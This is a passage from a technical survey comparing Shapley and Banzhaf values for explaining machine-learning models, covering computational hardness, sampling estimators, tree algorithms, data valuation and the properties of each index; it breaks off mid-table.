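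The result divides models into easy and hard ones. Decision trees, averages of many trees, and linear regressions are easy. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so the expected output is the sum, over all leaves, of the leaf's prediction times the probability of reaching it. A tree for our classifier could test A, then B, then C. It outputs 1 when A = B = 1, which has probability 1/4, or when A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, which has probability 1/8, so the expected output is 3/8.

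Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing feature scores for logistic regression is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as the #P-complete counting problems, even though the model looks just as simple. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum u of the features and converts it into a probability with the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>). With very large weights, the curve is almost a step. If four features have weights proportional to 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the step lies between 9 and 10, the output is almost exactly that of the weighted voting game [10; 6, 5, 4, 3].

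Seven of this game's 16 coalitions win, so the average output is almost 7/16. The weight of each coalition and the weight of the features it leaves out add up to 18, so exactly one of the two sides wins, unless both weigh 9 and neither wins. The number of coalitions that weigh exactly 9 is therefore 16 − 2 × 7 = 2. A method that could compute the average output of every logistic regression could be used to count such solutions for any list of numbers, which is the problem that makes voting power hard to compute.

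Logistic regression is a special case of neural networks whose units use the same S-shaped curve, so computing exact scores for these networks is at least as hard. As with voting, these results concern exact scores in the worst case. We can estimate an average output quite well by running the model on random inputs.

### Two expected outputs instead of 2n

*When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado, 2025) extended the method to other semivalues. For a single feature, each value of z requires two expected outputs, so n values require 2n. The Shapley value requires all 2n because it gives different weights to the totals for different sizes.

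The Banzhaf value needs only two. It counts every coalition equally, which is what setting z = 1 does. At (1, 1, 1), A's Banzhaf score is the difference we have already found:

15/16 − 15/32 = 15/32

The direct calculation also gives (3/8 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 15/32. In general, we fix each of the other features at its present value with probability 1/2 and otherwise draw it from its usual distribution. The Banzhaf score is the amount that fixing the chosen feature adds to the expected output. The Shapley value averages this amount over all values of that probability from 0 to 1.

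With 100 features, this method needs 200 expected outputs to compute one feature's Shapley value and two to compute its Banzhaf value. Both numbers are small enough for a computer, so the difference does not make any model easy for one score and hard for the other. Barceló and colleagues also prove the converse, that computing a semivalue's scores is at least as hard as computing expected outputs if the semivalue gives any weight to the empty coalition, as both the Shapley and Banzhaf values do.

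A score that gives the empty coalition no weight can be much easier to compute. The counterfactual value, for example, counts only a feature's contribution to the coalition of all the others, so we can compute it by varying that feature while keeping the rest fixed. This is quick even for a logistic regression.

The difference between the two methods grows when we score pairs of features. The *interaction* of B and C is the average of

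v(S with B and C) − v(S with B) − v(S with C) + v(S)

over the coalitions S that contain neither. With Banzhaf weights, this takes four expected outputs, however many features the model has. For our classifier they are 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 and 9/16, so the interaction is 3/4 − 3/4 − 3/4 + 9/16 = −3/16. It is negative because B and C can replace each other. With Shapley weights, the number of expected outputs for a pair is 3(n − 1), or 297 for a model with 100 features.

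### Dependent features and ensembles that vote

Real features are rarely independent, and with conditional averaging this can make scores hard to compute even for a trivial model. Van den Broeck and colleagues considered a model that returns one of its features, X, in data where the other features are independent once X is known. The value v(S) is the probability that X is 1, given the features in S. Each known feature adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, so v(S) is the logistic function of a sum. Comparing X's score with a threshold is then NP-hard, by an argument much like the one for logistic regression.

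Marzouk and colleagues asked whether the other value functions have the same problem. They studied data from *hidden Markov models*, which generate features one after another from an unobserved state that changes at each step. These models include independent features and any finite dataset as special cases.

| Model | Baseline | Marginal averaging | Conditional averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, average of trees | easy | easy | hard |
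| Ensemble of trees that vote on a class | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural network | hard | hard | hard |

"Easy" means that the running time grows only as a power of the size of the model and of the data description. Whether we can expect exact scores for the models in the first row therefore depends on whether we use marginal or conditional averaging.

Additivity no longer helps in the second row because the ensemble votes, even though it is built from the same trees as one that averages. Suppose each tree tests one feature and the ensemble outputs 1 if its weighted votes reach a threshold. At the input (1, ..., 1) with a baseline of zeros, the features' Shapley scores are the Shapley–Shubik indices of a weighted voting game, which are #P-complete to compute. We can often avoid this difficulty by explaining the ensemble's average or total score instead of the class it chooses.

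Marzouk and colleagues also averaged each feature's score over all inputs to measure its overall importance, and found that this average is often easy to compute when the individual scores are. But with conditional averaging, the mean of v(S) over all inputs equals the model's mean output for every coalition S, so every feature's average score is zero, whatever its importance.

### Both scores as least-squares fits

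Feature scores for neural networks have to be approximated, and the best-known methods do this by fitting a simple model to v. An additive model gives each feature i a number x<sub>i</sub> and predicts v(S) by adding up the numbers for the features in S, plus a constant. A least-squares fit minimises the sum of the squared errors. The best x<sub>i</sub> are the Banzhaf values if every coalition counts equally, and the Shapley values if coalitions are weighted by size in a particular way.

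Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, proved the Banzhaf result for every game, which Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman had done for simple games in 1992. The proof represents feature i by +1/2 in the coalitions that contain it and −1/2 in the others. Two features have the same sign in half of all coalitions and opposite signs in the other half, so the products of their entries add up to zero. This means that we can fit each feature on its own, ignoring the others. The best number for feature i is

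x<sub>i</sub> = (sum of ±1/2 × v(S)) / (sum of (±1/2)²)

The numerator is half the difference between the total value of the coalitions with i and the total value of those without it. Dividing it by the denominator, 2<sup>n</sup>/4, gives the full difference divided by 2<sup>n−1</sup>, which is the Banzhaf value.

For the committee's vote, the game we get with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the best fit is

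v(S) ≈ −1/4 + 3/4 (if A is in S) + 1/4 (if B is) + 1/4 (if C is)

This additive model predicts 1/2 for A alone, whose true value is 0, and 3/4 for A and B together, whose true value is 1. No additive model can do better overall, because A's contribution depends on whether B or C is present.

The Shapley version requires the fit to be exact for the empty coalition and the coalition of all features. Every other coalition of s features has the weight

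w(s) = 1 / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five.

To see why this gives the Shapley values, take two features i and j and move a tiny amount from x<sub>j</sub> to x<sub>i</sub>. This changes the predictions only for coalitions that contain exactly one of them. We can pair these coalitions as T with i and T with j, where T contains neither. At the best fit, such a move cannot reduce the total squared error, which implies that

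x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub> = weighted average, over all T, of [v(T with i) − v(T with j)]

Each set T of t features has a weight proportional to w(t + 1), which is proportional to t! × (n − t − 2)!. Subtracting the formula for j's Shapley value from the formula for i's gives the same weighted average, so the fitted numbers have the same differences as the Shapley values. They also have the same total, because the fit is exact for the coalition of all features. The fitted numbers therefore equal the Shapley values.

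For A and B in the committee, T can be empty or contain only C, and the two cases have equal weight. Since v(A) − v(B) = 0 and v(AC) − v(BC) = 1, x<sub>A</sub> − x<sub>B</sub> = 1/2. B and C have equal scores and the total is 1, so A scores 2/3 and B and C score 1/6 each.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that a weighted fit of this kind finds every semivalue, up to a constant that is the same for all features. This is enough to rank the features, but to find the scores themselves we also need their sum. Efficiency gives the sum for the Shapley value, and the unweighted fit gives the right sum for the Banzhaf value. For other semivalues, we would have to estimate it separately, which introduces another error.

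### KernelSHAP and Kernel Banzhaf

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP in 2017, samples coalitions, computes v for each and fits the additive model to the results. It selects each coalition with probability proportional to w(s), so it selects very small and very large ones most often. Each value of v helps estimate every feature's score, whereas a marginal contribution helps estimate only one.

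Later versions improve the sampling by pairing each sampled coalition with the coalition of all the remaining features, so that every feature is present in exactly half of the sample. They also avoid repeats when there are few coalitions of a given size, such as the n coalitions with one feature each.

Using w(s) as a sampling probability is only a rule of thumb. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced w(s) with *leverage scores*, which measure how strongly one data point can influence a fit. With these scores, the new method, Leverage SHAP, picks a size from 1 to n − 1, all equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. With ten features, KernelSHAP is almost three times as likely to pick size one as size five.

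Musco and Witter proved that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to n log n is enough for a fit almost as good as the best possible. In their experiments, their method's error was about half that of the KernelSHAP program in the SHAP library. Nobody had proved such a guarantee for KernelSHAP itself until Tyler Chen and colleagues did in 2025.

Kernel Banzhaf is even simpler. It tosses a coin for each feature to choose a coalition, pairs it with the coalition of the remaining features, and finds the unweighted fit. Liu and colleagues compared it with two earlier methods on eight datasets, allowing each method 20 evaluations of v per feature. They measured the *relative squared error*, the sum of the squared errors in the scores divided by the sum of the squared true scores. These are the median errors over 50 runs for four of the datasets.

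| Dataset | Features | Separate sampling | Maximum sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

*Separate sampling* estimates one feature at a time from random marginal contributions. Each contribution takes two evaluations, so a budget of 20 evaluations per feature provides only ten contributions. *Maximum sample reuse* averages v over the sampled coalitions that contain a feature and subtracts the average over those that do not. This uses every evaluation for every feature but is very noisy. If a model predicts house prices of around £300,000 and a feature adds £1,000, random differences between the two groups of coalitions can easily hide its effect. Kernel Banzhaf also uses every evaluation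 for every feature, but its fit corrects for which other features happen to be in each group.

The value function may itself contain errors, because marginal averaging usually uses a limited number of cases. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to v, Kernel Banzhaf remained the most accurate method at low noise levels, but maximum sample reuse matched it at high ones. Separate sampling was the least accurate because it subtracts one noisy number from another each time.

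### Exact scores for trees

For decision trees, we can avoid sampling. If the features are independent and no path tests the same feature twice, the chance of reaching a leaf is a product with one factor for each feature on the path. For a known feature, the factor is 1 if the input's value agrees with the path and 0 otherwise. For an unknown feature, it is the probability that its value agrees with the path.

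We find a feature's Banzhaf value by replacing every other feature's factor with the average of its values when that feature is known and when it is unknown. In our classifier's tree, the leaf with A = B = 1 contributes 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 to A's score, because knowing A raises A's factor by 1/2 and B's average factor is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4. At the leaf with A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, B's average factor is (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4, because the input's value of B doesn't match the path. C's average factor is 3/4, so this leaf contributes 1/2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/32. The total is again 15/32.

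The Shapley value depends on how many features are known, so each factor becomes a short polynomial instead of a single number. Multiplying these polynomials along a path of d features takes about d² steps, compared with about d for the Banzhaf value. Both calculations are fast enough for most purposes, but the difference can matter when a model has thousands of deep trees and must make millions of predictions.

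TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, has this d² cost in its original form. For a feature outside the coalition, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training cases. Lundberg and colleagues presented this as conditional averaging, but Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample with two features, D and E. Of six training cases, two have D = 0 and E = 0, two have D = 1 and E = 1, one has D = 0 and E = 1, and one has D = 1 and E = 0. Given E = 0, the probability that D = 0 is 2/3. But if a tree tests D first, TreeSHAP gives the two branches equal weight, because D = 0 in three of the six cases.

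The scores therefore depend on how the tree is arranged, which is a serious weakness because they are supposed to explain the model's predictions. Suppose the model outputs 1 only when D and E are both 1, and the input is (1, 1). A tree that tests D first gives D a score of 5/12 and E a score of 1/4. A tree that tests E first makes the same predictions but reverses the two scores. Marginal and conditional averaging both give each feature 1/3. Filom's *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* gives a similar example in which the two trees also fit the data almost equally well.

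TreeSHAP's other version uses true marginal averaging and does not have this problem, but its running time is proportional to the number of background cases it averages over. Filom avoids this dependence for CatBoost, a popular program whose trees apply the same test at every branch on a given level. Such a tree of depth eight tests at most eight features, even if the model uses hundreds. The other features are null players in that tree, and the tree's feature scores are the same for every input that reaches a given leaf. We can therefore calculate the scores for each leaf once and store them in a table.

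Ignoring constant factors, TreeSHAP's original version takes about 16,000 steps per prediction for one such tree with 256 leaves, and the marginal version with 1,000 background cases takes about 256,000. With stored tables, each prediction takes about eight steps, after an initial calculation of about 13 million. In Filom's test on a physics dataset, the tables for 1,000 trees took 19 seconds to prepare on 16 processor cores and filled 32 megabytes. Scoring 100 predictions then took 0.07 seconds. The same approach works for Banzhaf values.

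### Learning the game before sampling it

KernelSHAP and Kernel Banzhaf work best when v is nearly additive. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, allow a more flexible approximation. They compute v for a sample of coalitions and train a second model, g, to predict v(S) from S. Because both scores are additive,

score in v = score in g + score in (v − g)

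If g is an ensemble of trees, we can compute the first term exactly. Only the second term needs sampling, and if g is accurate, the values of v − g are small and so is the sampling error. To keep the estimates unbiased, the method divides the sample into ten parts, trains g on nine, uses the remaining part to estimate the second term, and averages the results over the ten choices of that part.

They tested the method on eight datasets, using a baseline value function and 40 evaluations per feature. The models with fewer than 30 features were neural networks, for which they found the true scores by going through every coalition. The larger models were random forests, whose scores they could compute exactly. The table gives mean relative squared errors for Shapley values, in units of 0.0001, from the October 2026 revision.

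| Method | All eight datasets | Adult | Bike Sharing | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling random orderings | 14.8 | 42.6 | 58.7 | 0.27 |
| KernelSHAP | 8.8 | 15.7 | 28.1 | 0.13 |
| Leverage SHAP | 4.6 | 5.4 | 19.1 | 0.09 |
| Regression-adjusted, linear g | 5.4 | 8.3 | 22.0 | 0.08 |
| Regression-adjusted, trees for g | 1.4 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.0003 |

On average, the version with trees had less than a third of the error of Leverage SHAP, the best earlier method, and it was more accurate on seven of the eight datasets. The error fell most, by a factor of about 280, on the health survey NHANES. The model explained there was a random forest, which trees can approximate especially well. But the error also fell about 30-fold on Adult, a census dataset, where the model was a neural network.

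These are squared errors, so the practical differences are smaller than they look. An error of 0.00014 means the estimates are typically off by about 1.2% of the overall size of the scores, compared with about 3% for KernelSHAP. Someone who only wants the three most important features will often get the same answer from either method, unless two scores are very close.

For Banzhaf values on the larger datasets, the mean error was 0.00006 with trees and 0.00015 with the linear version, which starts from Kernel Banzhaf. The Shapley errors were 0.00009 and 0.00032, so the Banzhaf values were somewhat easier to estimate. Witter and colleagues report that, across twelve semivalues, the error with trees was 390 times lower than with the best earlier method. That comparison excludes Leverage SHAP and Kernel Banzhaf, which work for only one semivalue each, so it gives little evidence about Shapley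 and Banzhaf values, the two scores people use most.

With few evaluations, g approximates v poorly, and KernelSHAP is more accurate than this method. Training ten sets of trees also takes time. A version that uses the same sample for training and correction ran 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast, but its error was typically 1.8 times as large. The extra work is worthwhile when each evaluation of v is slow, as it is for a large neural network.

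### Scores with margins of error

Even an exact score describes only the model we happened to train. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, ask how much a tree's scores could change if a few more training cases arrived. They keep the tree's questions fixed and let only the predictions at its leaves vary. If a leaf contains N training cases, of which k belong to the class of interest, its prediction is k/N. If m more cases arrive and we do not know their classes, the prediction could be anywhere from

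k/(N + m) to (k + m)/(N + m)

A feature's score is a weighted sum of the leaves' predictions, and the weights do not depend on those predictions, so the range of possible scores is easy to find. In the tree for our classifier, the leaf with A = B = 1 has a weight of 3/8 in A's Banzhaf score. Suppose this leaf contains eight training cases, all of class 1. Two more cases of unknown class could bring its prediction as low as 8/10 and reduce A's score by 3/8 × 2/10 = 0.075, from 0.469 to 0.394.

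In practice, we don't know which leaves new cases will reach, so Zhu and colleagues consider both the worst case and an average over random arrivals. Each further case in the same leaf changes the prediction by less than the one before, so we can find the worst case by adding cases one at a time, each to the leaf where it changes the score most. Only the weights in the calculation differ between Shapley and Banzhaf scores.

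These ranges help us judge whether to compute the scores more accurately. If two additional training cases could change a score by 16%, an estimate within 1% of the exact score is more precise than we need. The ranges leave out part of the uncertainty, because retraining on new data could also change the tree's splits.

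## Shapley or Banzhaf weights for models, 2017 to 2026

Take a model with four features, each 0 or 1, and the output

f = x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> + 0.3x<sub>4</sub>

At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 1.3. With a baseline of zeros, x<sub>4</sub> adds 0.3 to every coalition it joins, so it scores 0.3 on both indices. The feature x<sub>1</sub> adds 1 if x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> are both present and nothing otherwise. Its Banzhaf score is 1/4, because x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> are both present in a quarter of the coalitions it can join, and its Shapley score is 1/3, because they both come before it in a third of the orderings.

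| | x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub> (each) | x<sub>4</sub> | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 0.3 | 1.05 |

The Shapley value ranks x<sub>4</sub> last and the Banzhaf value ranks it first. The two indices always agree on rank in weighted voting games, but they can disagree here because neither x<sub>1</sub> nor x<sub>4</sub> is at least as useful as the other in every coalition. x<sub>4</sub> adds more on its own, while x<sub>1</sub> adds more once x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> are present.

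The two rankings measure different things. The Shapley value divides the 1.3 points among the features, so the three that together produce the first point get a third of a point each. The Banzhaf value is the average effect of switching a feature from 0 to 1 when fair coin tosses set the others. If each of the others is instead set to 1 with probability p, x<sub>1</sub> adds p² on average, which is more than 0.3 once p exceeds about 0.55.

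The value function can matter more than the weights. Suppose we average over absent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, instead of setting them to zero. Then x<sub>1</sub> scores 0.29 on the Shapley value and 0.28 on the Banzhaf value, and x<sub>4</sub> scores 0.15 on both, so the disagreement disappears.

### Features that never change the result

In *Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices*, Kulynych and Troncoso (2017) made an early argument for using Banzhaf's count to find features that a classifier can do without. They scored each feature by how often changing it changes the predicted class, as Datta and colleagues had, but over all possible inputs instead of a dataset. A feature that scores zero never changes the class, so removing it cannot reduce accuracy, although the model's confidence may change.

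The score counts changes in both directions as positive, because signed contributions can cancel. If a classifier outputs 1 only when exactly one of two features is 1, changing the first feature always changes the class. But that feature's ordinary Shapley and Banzhaf values are both zero, because it adds 1 when the second feature is 0 and subtracts 1 when the second feature is 1.

This guarantee is sound but gives no reason to prefer Banzhaf weights, because any index that ignores signs and gives every coalition some weight is zero for exactly the same features. The guarantee also requires exact scores, not estimates from samples.

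Kulynych and Troncoso tested the score on a neural network trained on 267 heart scans, each described by 22 yes-or-no features, few enough to check all of the roughly four million possible inputs. The scores almost matched the average size of the network's gradients, which measure how strongly its output responds to small changes in each feature and take much less computation. One argument for counting all inputs equally is that an attacker who tampers with inputs need not choose ones that are common in the data.

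### Rankings on tree models

Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues compared the two indices on larger models in *Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value* (2022). They found that both indices gave essentially the same average importance scores, and they recommended the Banzhaf value, which is faster to compute and less prone to rounding errors.

In their 2021 preprint, Karczmarz and colleagues also compare the rankings for individual predictions. They used four datasets, ranging from 506 homes in Boston to 1.5 million flights, and trained two models on each. One was an ensemble of boosted trees at most ten levels deep, and the other was a single tree with a depth limit between 10 and 100. They then counted how many swaps would turn the Shapley ranking of the top features into the Banzhaf ranking. The table gives the average number of swaps per prediction.

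| Dataset | Boosted trees, top 3 | Boosted trees, top 10 | Single tree, top 3 | Single tree, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 0.02 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 6.79 |
| Flights | 0.23 | 3.08 | 0.84 | 6.39 |

The three most important features nearly always came in the same order for the boosted trees, but the rankings for the deepest single trees had little in common. Two random orderings of the same ten features are about seven swaps apart on average, close to the figures for health insurance and flights.

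Some of this disagreement may come from rounding errors. On an artificial tree in which only one feature matters, errors swamped the Shapley scores at a depth of about 50, while the Banzhaf scores remained accurate. Two programs for computing Shapley values also gave very different scores for the same prediction of the health-insurance tree. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how far the two indices themselves disagree on deep trees. The rounding errors are a fault of the programs that a more careful algorithm could presumably avoid, but they affect anyone using the programs now.

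Average scores over a whole dataset agreed better. For three of the four boosted models, Karczmarz and colleagues could not tell the charts of average absolute scores apart. They also proved that in one idealised case the weights make no difference at all. Suppose that all combinations of yes-or-no features are equally common, absent features are averaged over, and the model is monotone, meaning that changing a given feature from 0 to 1 never raises the output for some inputs and lowers it for others. Then, whatever the weights,

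average absolute score of i = ½ × average change in output when i changes

When the features in a coalition S are known, learning feature i's value moves the expected output by half the difference between the model's outputs with i at 1 and at 0, averaged over the features outside S. In a monotone model these differences all have the same sign, so none cancel. Averaging over all inputs then gives the same result for every S, and the weights on the coalitions therefore don't matter.

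For the classifier A and (B or C), the counts of 6, 2 and 2 changes over eight inputs give average absolute scores of 3/8 for A and 1/8 each for B and C under either index. In the four-feature model, the averages are 0.125 for each of the first three features and 0.15 for x<sub>4</sub>. The two indices can still give different scores for a particular input in that model, so the choice between them matters more for explaining one prediction than for describing the whole model.

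### Scoring training examples

The players can also be training examples, where v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in S. In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed scoring each example by its Shapley value. Low scores help to find mislabelled or useless data. But neural networks start from random settings and see their training data in random order, so training twice on the same examples gives different accuracies. We can average over many training runs, but this takes a lot of computation.

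Wang and Jia (2023), in *Data Banzhaf*, looked for the index whose rankings change least under this noise. They scored images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in the random choices made during training. The average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value, and 0.001 for the counterfactual value, which measures the effect of removing one example from the full set.

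Their theoretical explanation uses a *safety margin*, the smallest change to v that can overturn a clear ranking of two players. As in the least-squares fits, the difference between the scores of players i and j is a weighted average of the gaps v(T with i) − v(T with j) over all coalitions T that contain neither. Let a(T) be the weights, which add up to 1. Wang and Jia call i and j *τ-distinguishable* if the average gap is at least τ for every size of T. They measure a change to v by squaring the change in each coalition's value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The smallest change that can eliminate i's lead is then

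safety margin = τ / √(2 × sum of a(T)²)

The most damaging noise concentrates on the coalitions with the largest weights, so the best defence is to have no large weights. The sum of squares is smallest when all the weights are equal, as they are for the Banzhaf value. No other semivalue has a larger margin. (The published formulas omit the 2, which makes every margin too large by the same factor and does not affect the comparison.)

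With three players, the Shapley and Banzhaf margins are equal, because T is either empty or contains the one remaining player, and both values weight these two cases equally. With ten players, the Banzhaf margin is 2.7 times as large as the Shapley margin and 16 times as large as the counterfactual one. With twenty, the ratios are 39 and 512.

These ratios probably overstate the practical advantage. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the margin guards against the worst possible noise, while the noise in training is accidental. The definition also requires a gap of at least τ at every size, but one more example usually matters more to a training set of fifty than to one of five thousand. An index that favours small coalitions may therefore pick up a stronger signal, which could make up for its smaller margin.

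*Weighted Banzhaf values* allow for this by letting each of the other players join with a fixed probability other than one half. They are also semivalues, so their safety margins cannot be larger than the Banzhaf value's. However, Li and Yu's *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* found in experiments that the ordinary Banzhaf value is not always the most robust of the family. This does not contradict Wang and Jia's theorem, because the noise in the experiments was not the worst possible. Someone who can measure the noise may therefore do better by choosing the probability to suit it.

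### Stable rankings and useful ones

A stable ranking is not necessarily useful, so Wang and Jia also tested how useful the scores were on 13 datasets. In one test, they trained neural networks using higher-scoring examples more often. Banzhaf scores gave the highest accuracy on ten datasets and tied with Shapley scores on another. Their advantage over Shapley scores was typically less than one percentage point.

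In the other test, they gave a tenth of the training examples wrong labels and flagged the tenth with the lowest scores. Banzhaf scores found the wrong labels better than Shapley scores on eight datasets, equally well on one and worse on four. The F1 scores for five of the datasets show how much this varied. An F1 score here is roughly the share of wrong labels found, so guessing would give about 0.10.

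| Dataset | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Click | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Phoneme | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Fraud | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Wind | 0.36 | 0.57 |

On CIFAR-10, where the Banzhaf ranking had been so stable, it still missed almost four-fifths of the wrong labels.

### Distant neighbours

The difference between the weights is easy to see in a *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which gives a new case the most common class among the k training examples most similar to it. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) took a small dataset and added randomly labelled examples that were far from the cases to be classified. With k = 5, the new examples had Banzhaf values of almost zero and the original examples kept their scores. Under the Shapley value, the original examples lost over 25% of their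 total to the new ones.

In nearest-neighbor classification with k = 1, the r-th nearest example decides the prediction only if no nearer example is in the coalition. Under Banzhaf weights, each of the other examples joins the coalition independently with probability 1/2, so all r − 1 nearer examples are absent with probability 1/2<sup>r−1</sup>. Under Shapley weights, the examples arrive in random order, and the r-th arrives before all the nearer ones with probability 1/r. For the twentieth nearest example, the probability is about one in 524,000 under Banzhaf weights and one in 20 under Shapley weights.

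The Shapley value gives distant examples credit for the effect they would have in a tiny training set. Zhang and colleagues point out that a seller in a data market could exploit this by adding worthless examples, taking money from honest contributors.

But the Banzhaf value can also give good data almost no credit. Suppose there are twenty training examples, all of the correct class, and k = 1. Any one of them is enough for a correct prediction, so an example adds value only when it joins the empty coalition. Its Shapley value is 1/20, and the twenty scores add up to 1. Its Banzhaf value is 1/2<sup>19</sup>, and the scores add up to about 0.00004. Scores near zero are useful for deciding whether to collect more examples like these, because they reflect that no single example is needed, but they would be a poor basis for paying the people who supplied the data.

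### Repeated facts in a prompt

The same problem could arise when we ask which parts of a text led a language model to produce a statement. The players are passages in the text, and v(S) is the probability that the model produces the statement given only the passages in S. Li and colleagues note that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the Banzhaf value for this in 2024.

Suppose five passages repeat the same fact, and seeing at least one of them raises a statement's probability by 0.8. A sixth passage always adds 0.1. Each repeated passage has a Shapley value of 0.8/5 = 0.16 but a Banzhaf value of only 0.8/16 = 0.05, so the sixth passage ranks first by Banzhaf value. A reader looking for the source of the statement would want the Shapley ranking, which puts the repeated passages at the top. Someone choosing a single passage to delete might prefer the Banzhaf ranking, since deleting one of the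 five changes nothing. Karczmarz and colleagues tested trees, and Wang and Jia tested classifiers of images and tables, so their results may not carry over to language models.

### Scores that add up to the prediction

The main argument for the Shapley value is still efficiency. Karczmarz and colleagues favour the Banzhaf value, but they quote the view that efficiency is clearly desirable when people use the scores' numerical values, for example to estimate insurance premiums from credit records. They reply that efficiency comes with weights based on orderings, even though the order of a person's features means nothing. This is a fair objection to justifying the Shapley value by orderings, but it doesn't affect the justification from the axioms.

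For the four-feature model, the Banzhaf scores add up to 1.05 of the 1.3 points, leaving 0.25 unexplained. Multiplying each score by 1.3/1.05 restores the total and keeps the ranking, giving about 0.31 for each of the first three features and 0.37 for x<sub>4</sub>. But the rescaled scores are no longer average effects, and the scores for a sum of two models no longer equal the sum of the models' scores.

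Rescaling can also destroy the explanation. Naudot and colleagues give an example with three features. The value is 0 when no features are present, when all three are, or when only the first is, and it is 1 otherwise. The Banzhaf values are −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Rescaling them to add up to 0, the value of the full set, would mean multiplying each one by zero.

Shapley scores also have the advantage of being familiar. Zhu and colleagues attribute the broad adoption of these scores for tree models to fast programs such as TreeSHAP. Results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same index, but this doesn't make the index right for a particular question.

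Efficiency is no advantage when only the ranking matters. Li and colleagues judge a ranking by adding the players one at a time, from highest to lowest, and summing the values of v after each addition. In one of their examples, the Shapley ranking is the best possible in each of two four-player games but the worst possible in their sum. They trace this to additivity, which Banzhaf values share, so switching to Banzhaf weights does not remove the problem.

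### What each index guarantees

The guide by Naudot and colleagues sets out which traditional axioms and which of three newer properties each index satisfies. *Success* means that at least one feature has a non-zero score unless every coalition is worth zero. *Counterfactuality* means that a feature's score is positive if removing it from the full set lowers the value, negative if removing it raises the value, and zero if removing it leaves the value unchanged. *Quantitative counterfactuality* means that the score equals the value lost by that removal.

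| Property | Shapley | Banzhaf | Counterfactual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | no | no |
| Symmetry and null player | yes | yes | yes |
| Scores do not depend on players' names | yes | yes | yes |
| Success | if monotone | if monotone | if strictly monotone |
| Counterfactuality | if strictly monotone | if strictly monotone | yes |
| Quantitative counterfactuality | no | no | yes |

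Here a game is monotone if adding players never reduces a coalition's value, and strictly monotone if adding players always increases it. Efficiency is the only property in the table that distinguishes the Shapley value from the Banzhaf value.

The guide's introduction wrongly describes the Banzhaf index as a generalisation of the Shapley–Shubik index to cases where voting rights are unequal. Neither index generalises the other, and both allow unequal votes.

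Both indices can fail together when a model is not monotone. Naudot and colleagues consider three features whose coalitions are worth 1 if they contain one or two features and 0 if they contain none or all three. A classifier that detects disagreement gives this game at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Each feature adds 1 to the empty coalition, nothing to a coalition of one, and −1 to a coalition of two. Its scores are therefore

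Shapley: 1/3 + 0 + 0 − 1/3 = 0

Banzhaf: (1 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0

Every feature scores zero on both indices, although setting any one of them to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1. The counterfactual value, which is −1 for each feature, shows this effect but misses features that can replace each other, such as B and C in the committee. Naudot and colleagues advise people to decide what they want to know before choosing an index and, if the top feature changes with the index, to find out why.

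## Scores that return to the voting definition, 2020 to 2026

SHAP scores can mislead a reader who wants to know which features a prediction depends on, even if we compute them exactly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. They define relevance using logic. A *sufficient set* is a set of features whose current values guarantee the current prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is *minimal* if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

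The classifier f = A and (B or C) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1, 0). Fixing both A and B guarantees this output, but fixing only one of them does not. Fixing C at 0 never helps guarantee it, so AB is the only minimal sufficient set and C is irrelevant. With uniform averaging, the value function is as follows.

| Features known | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
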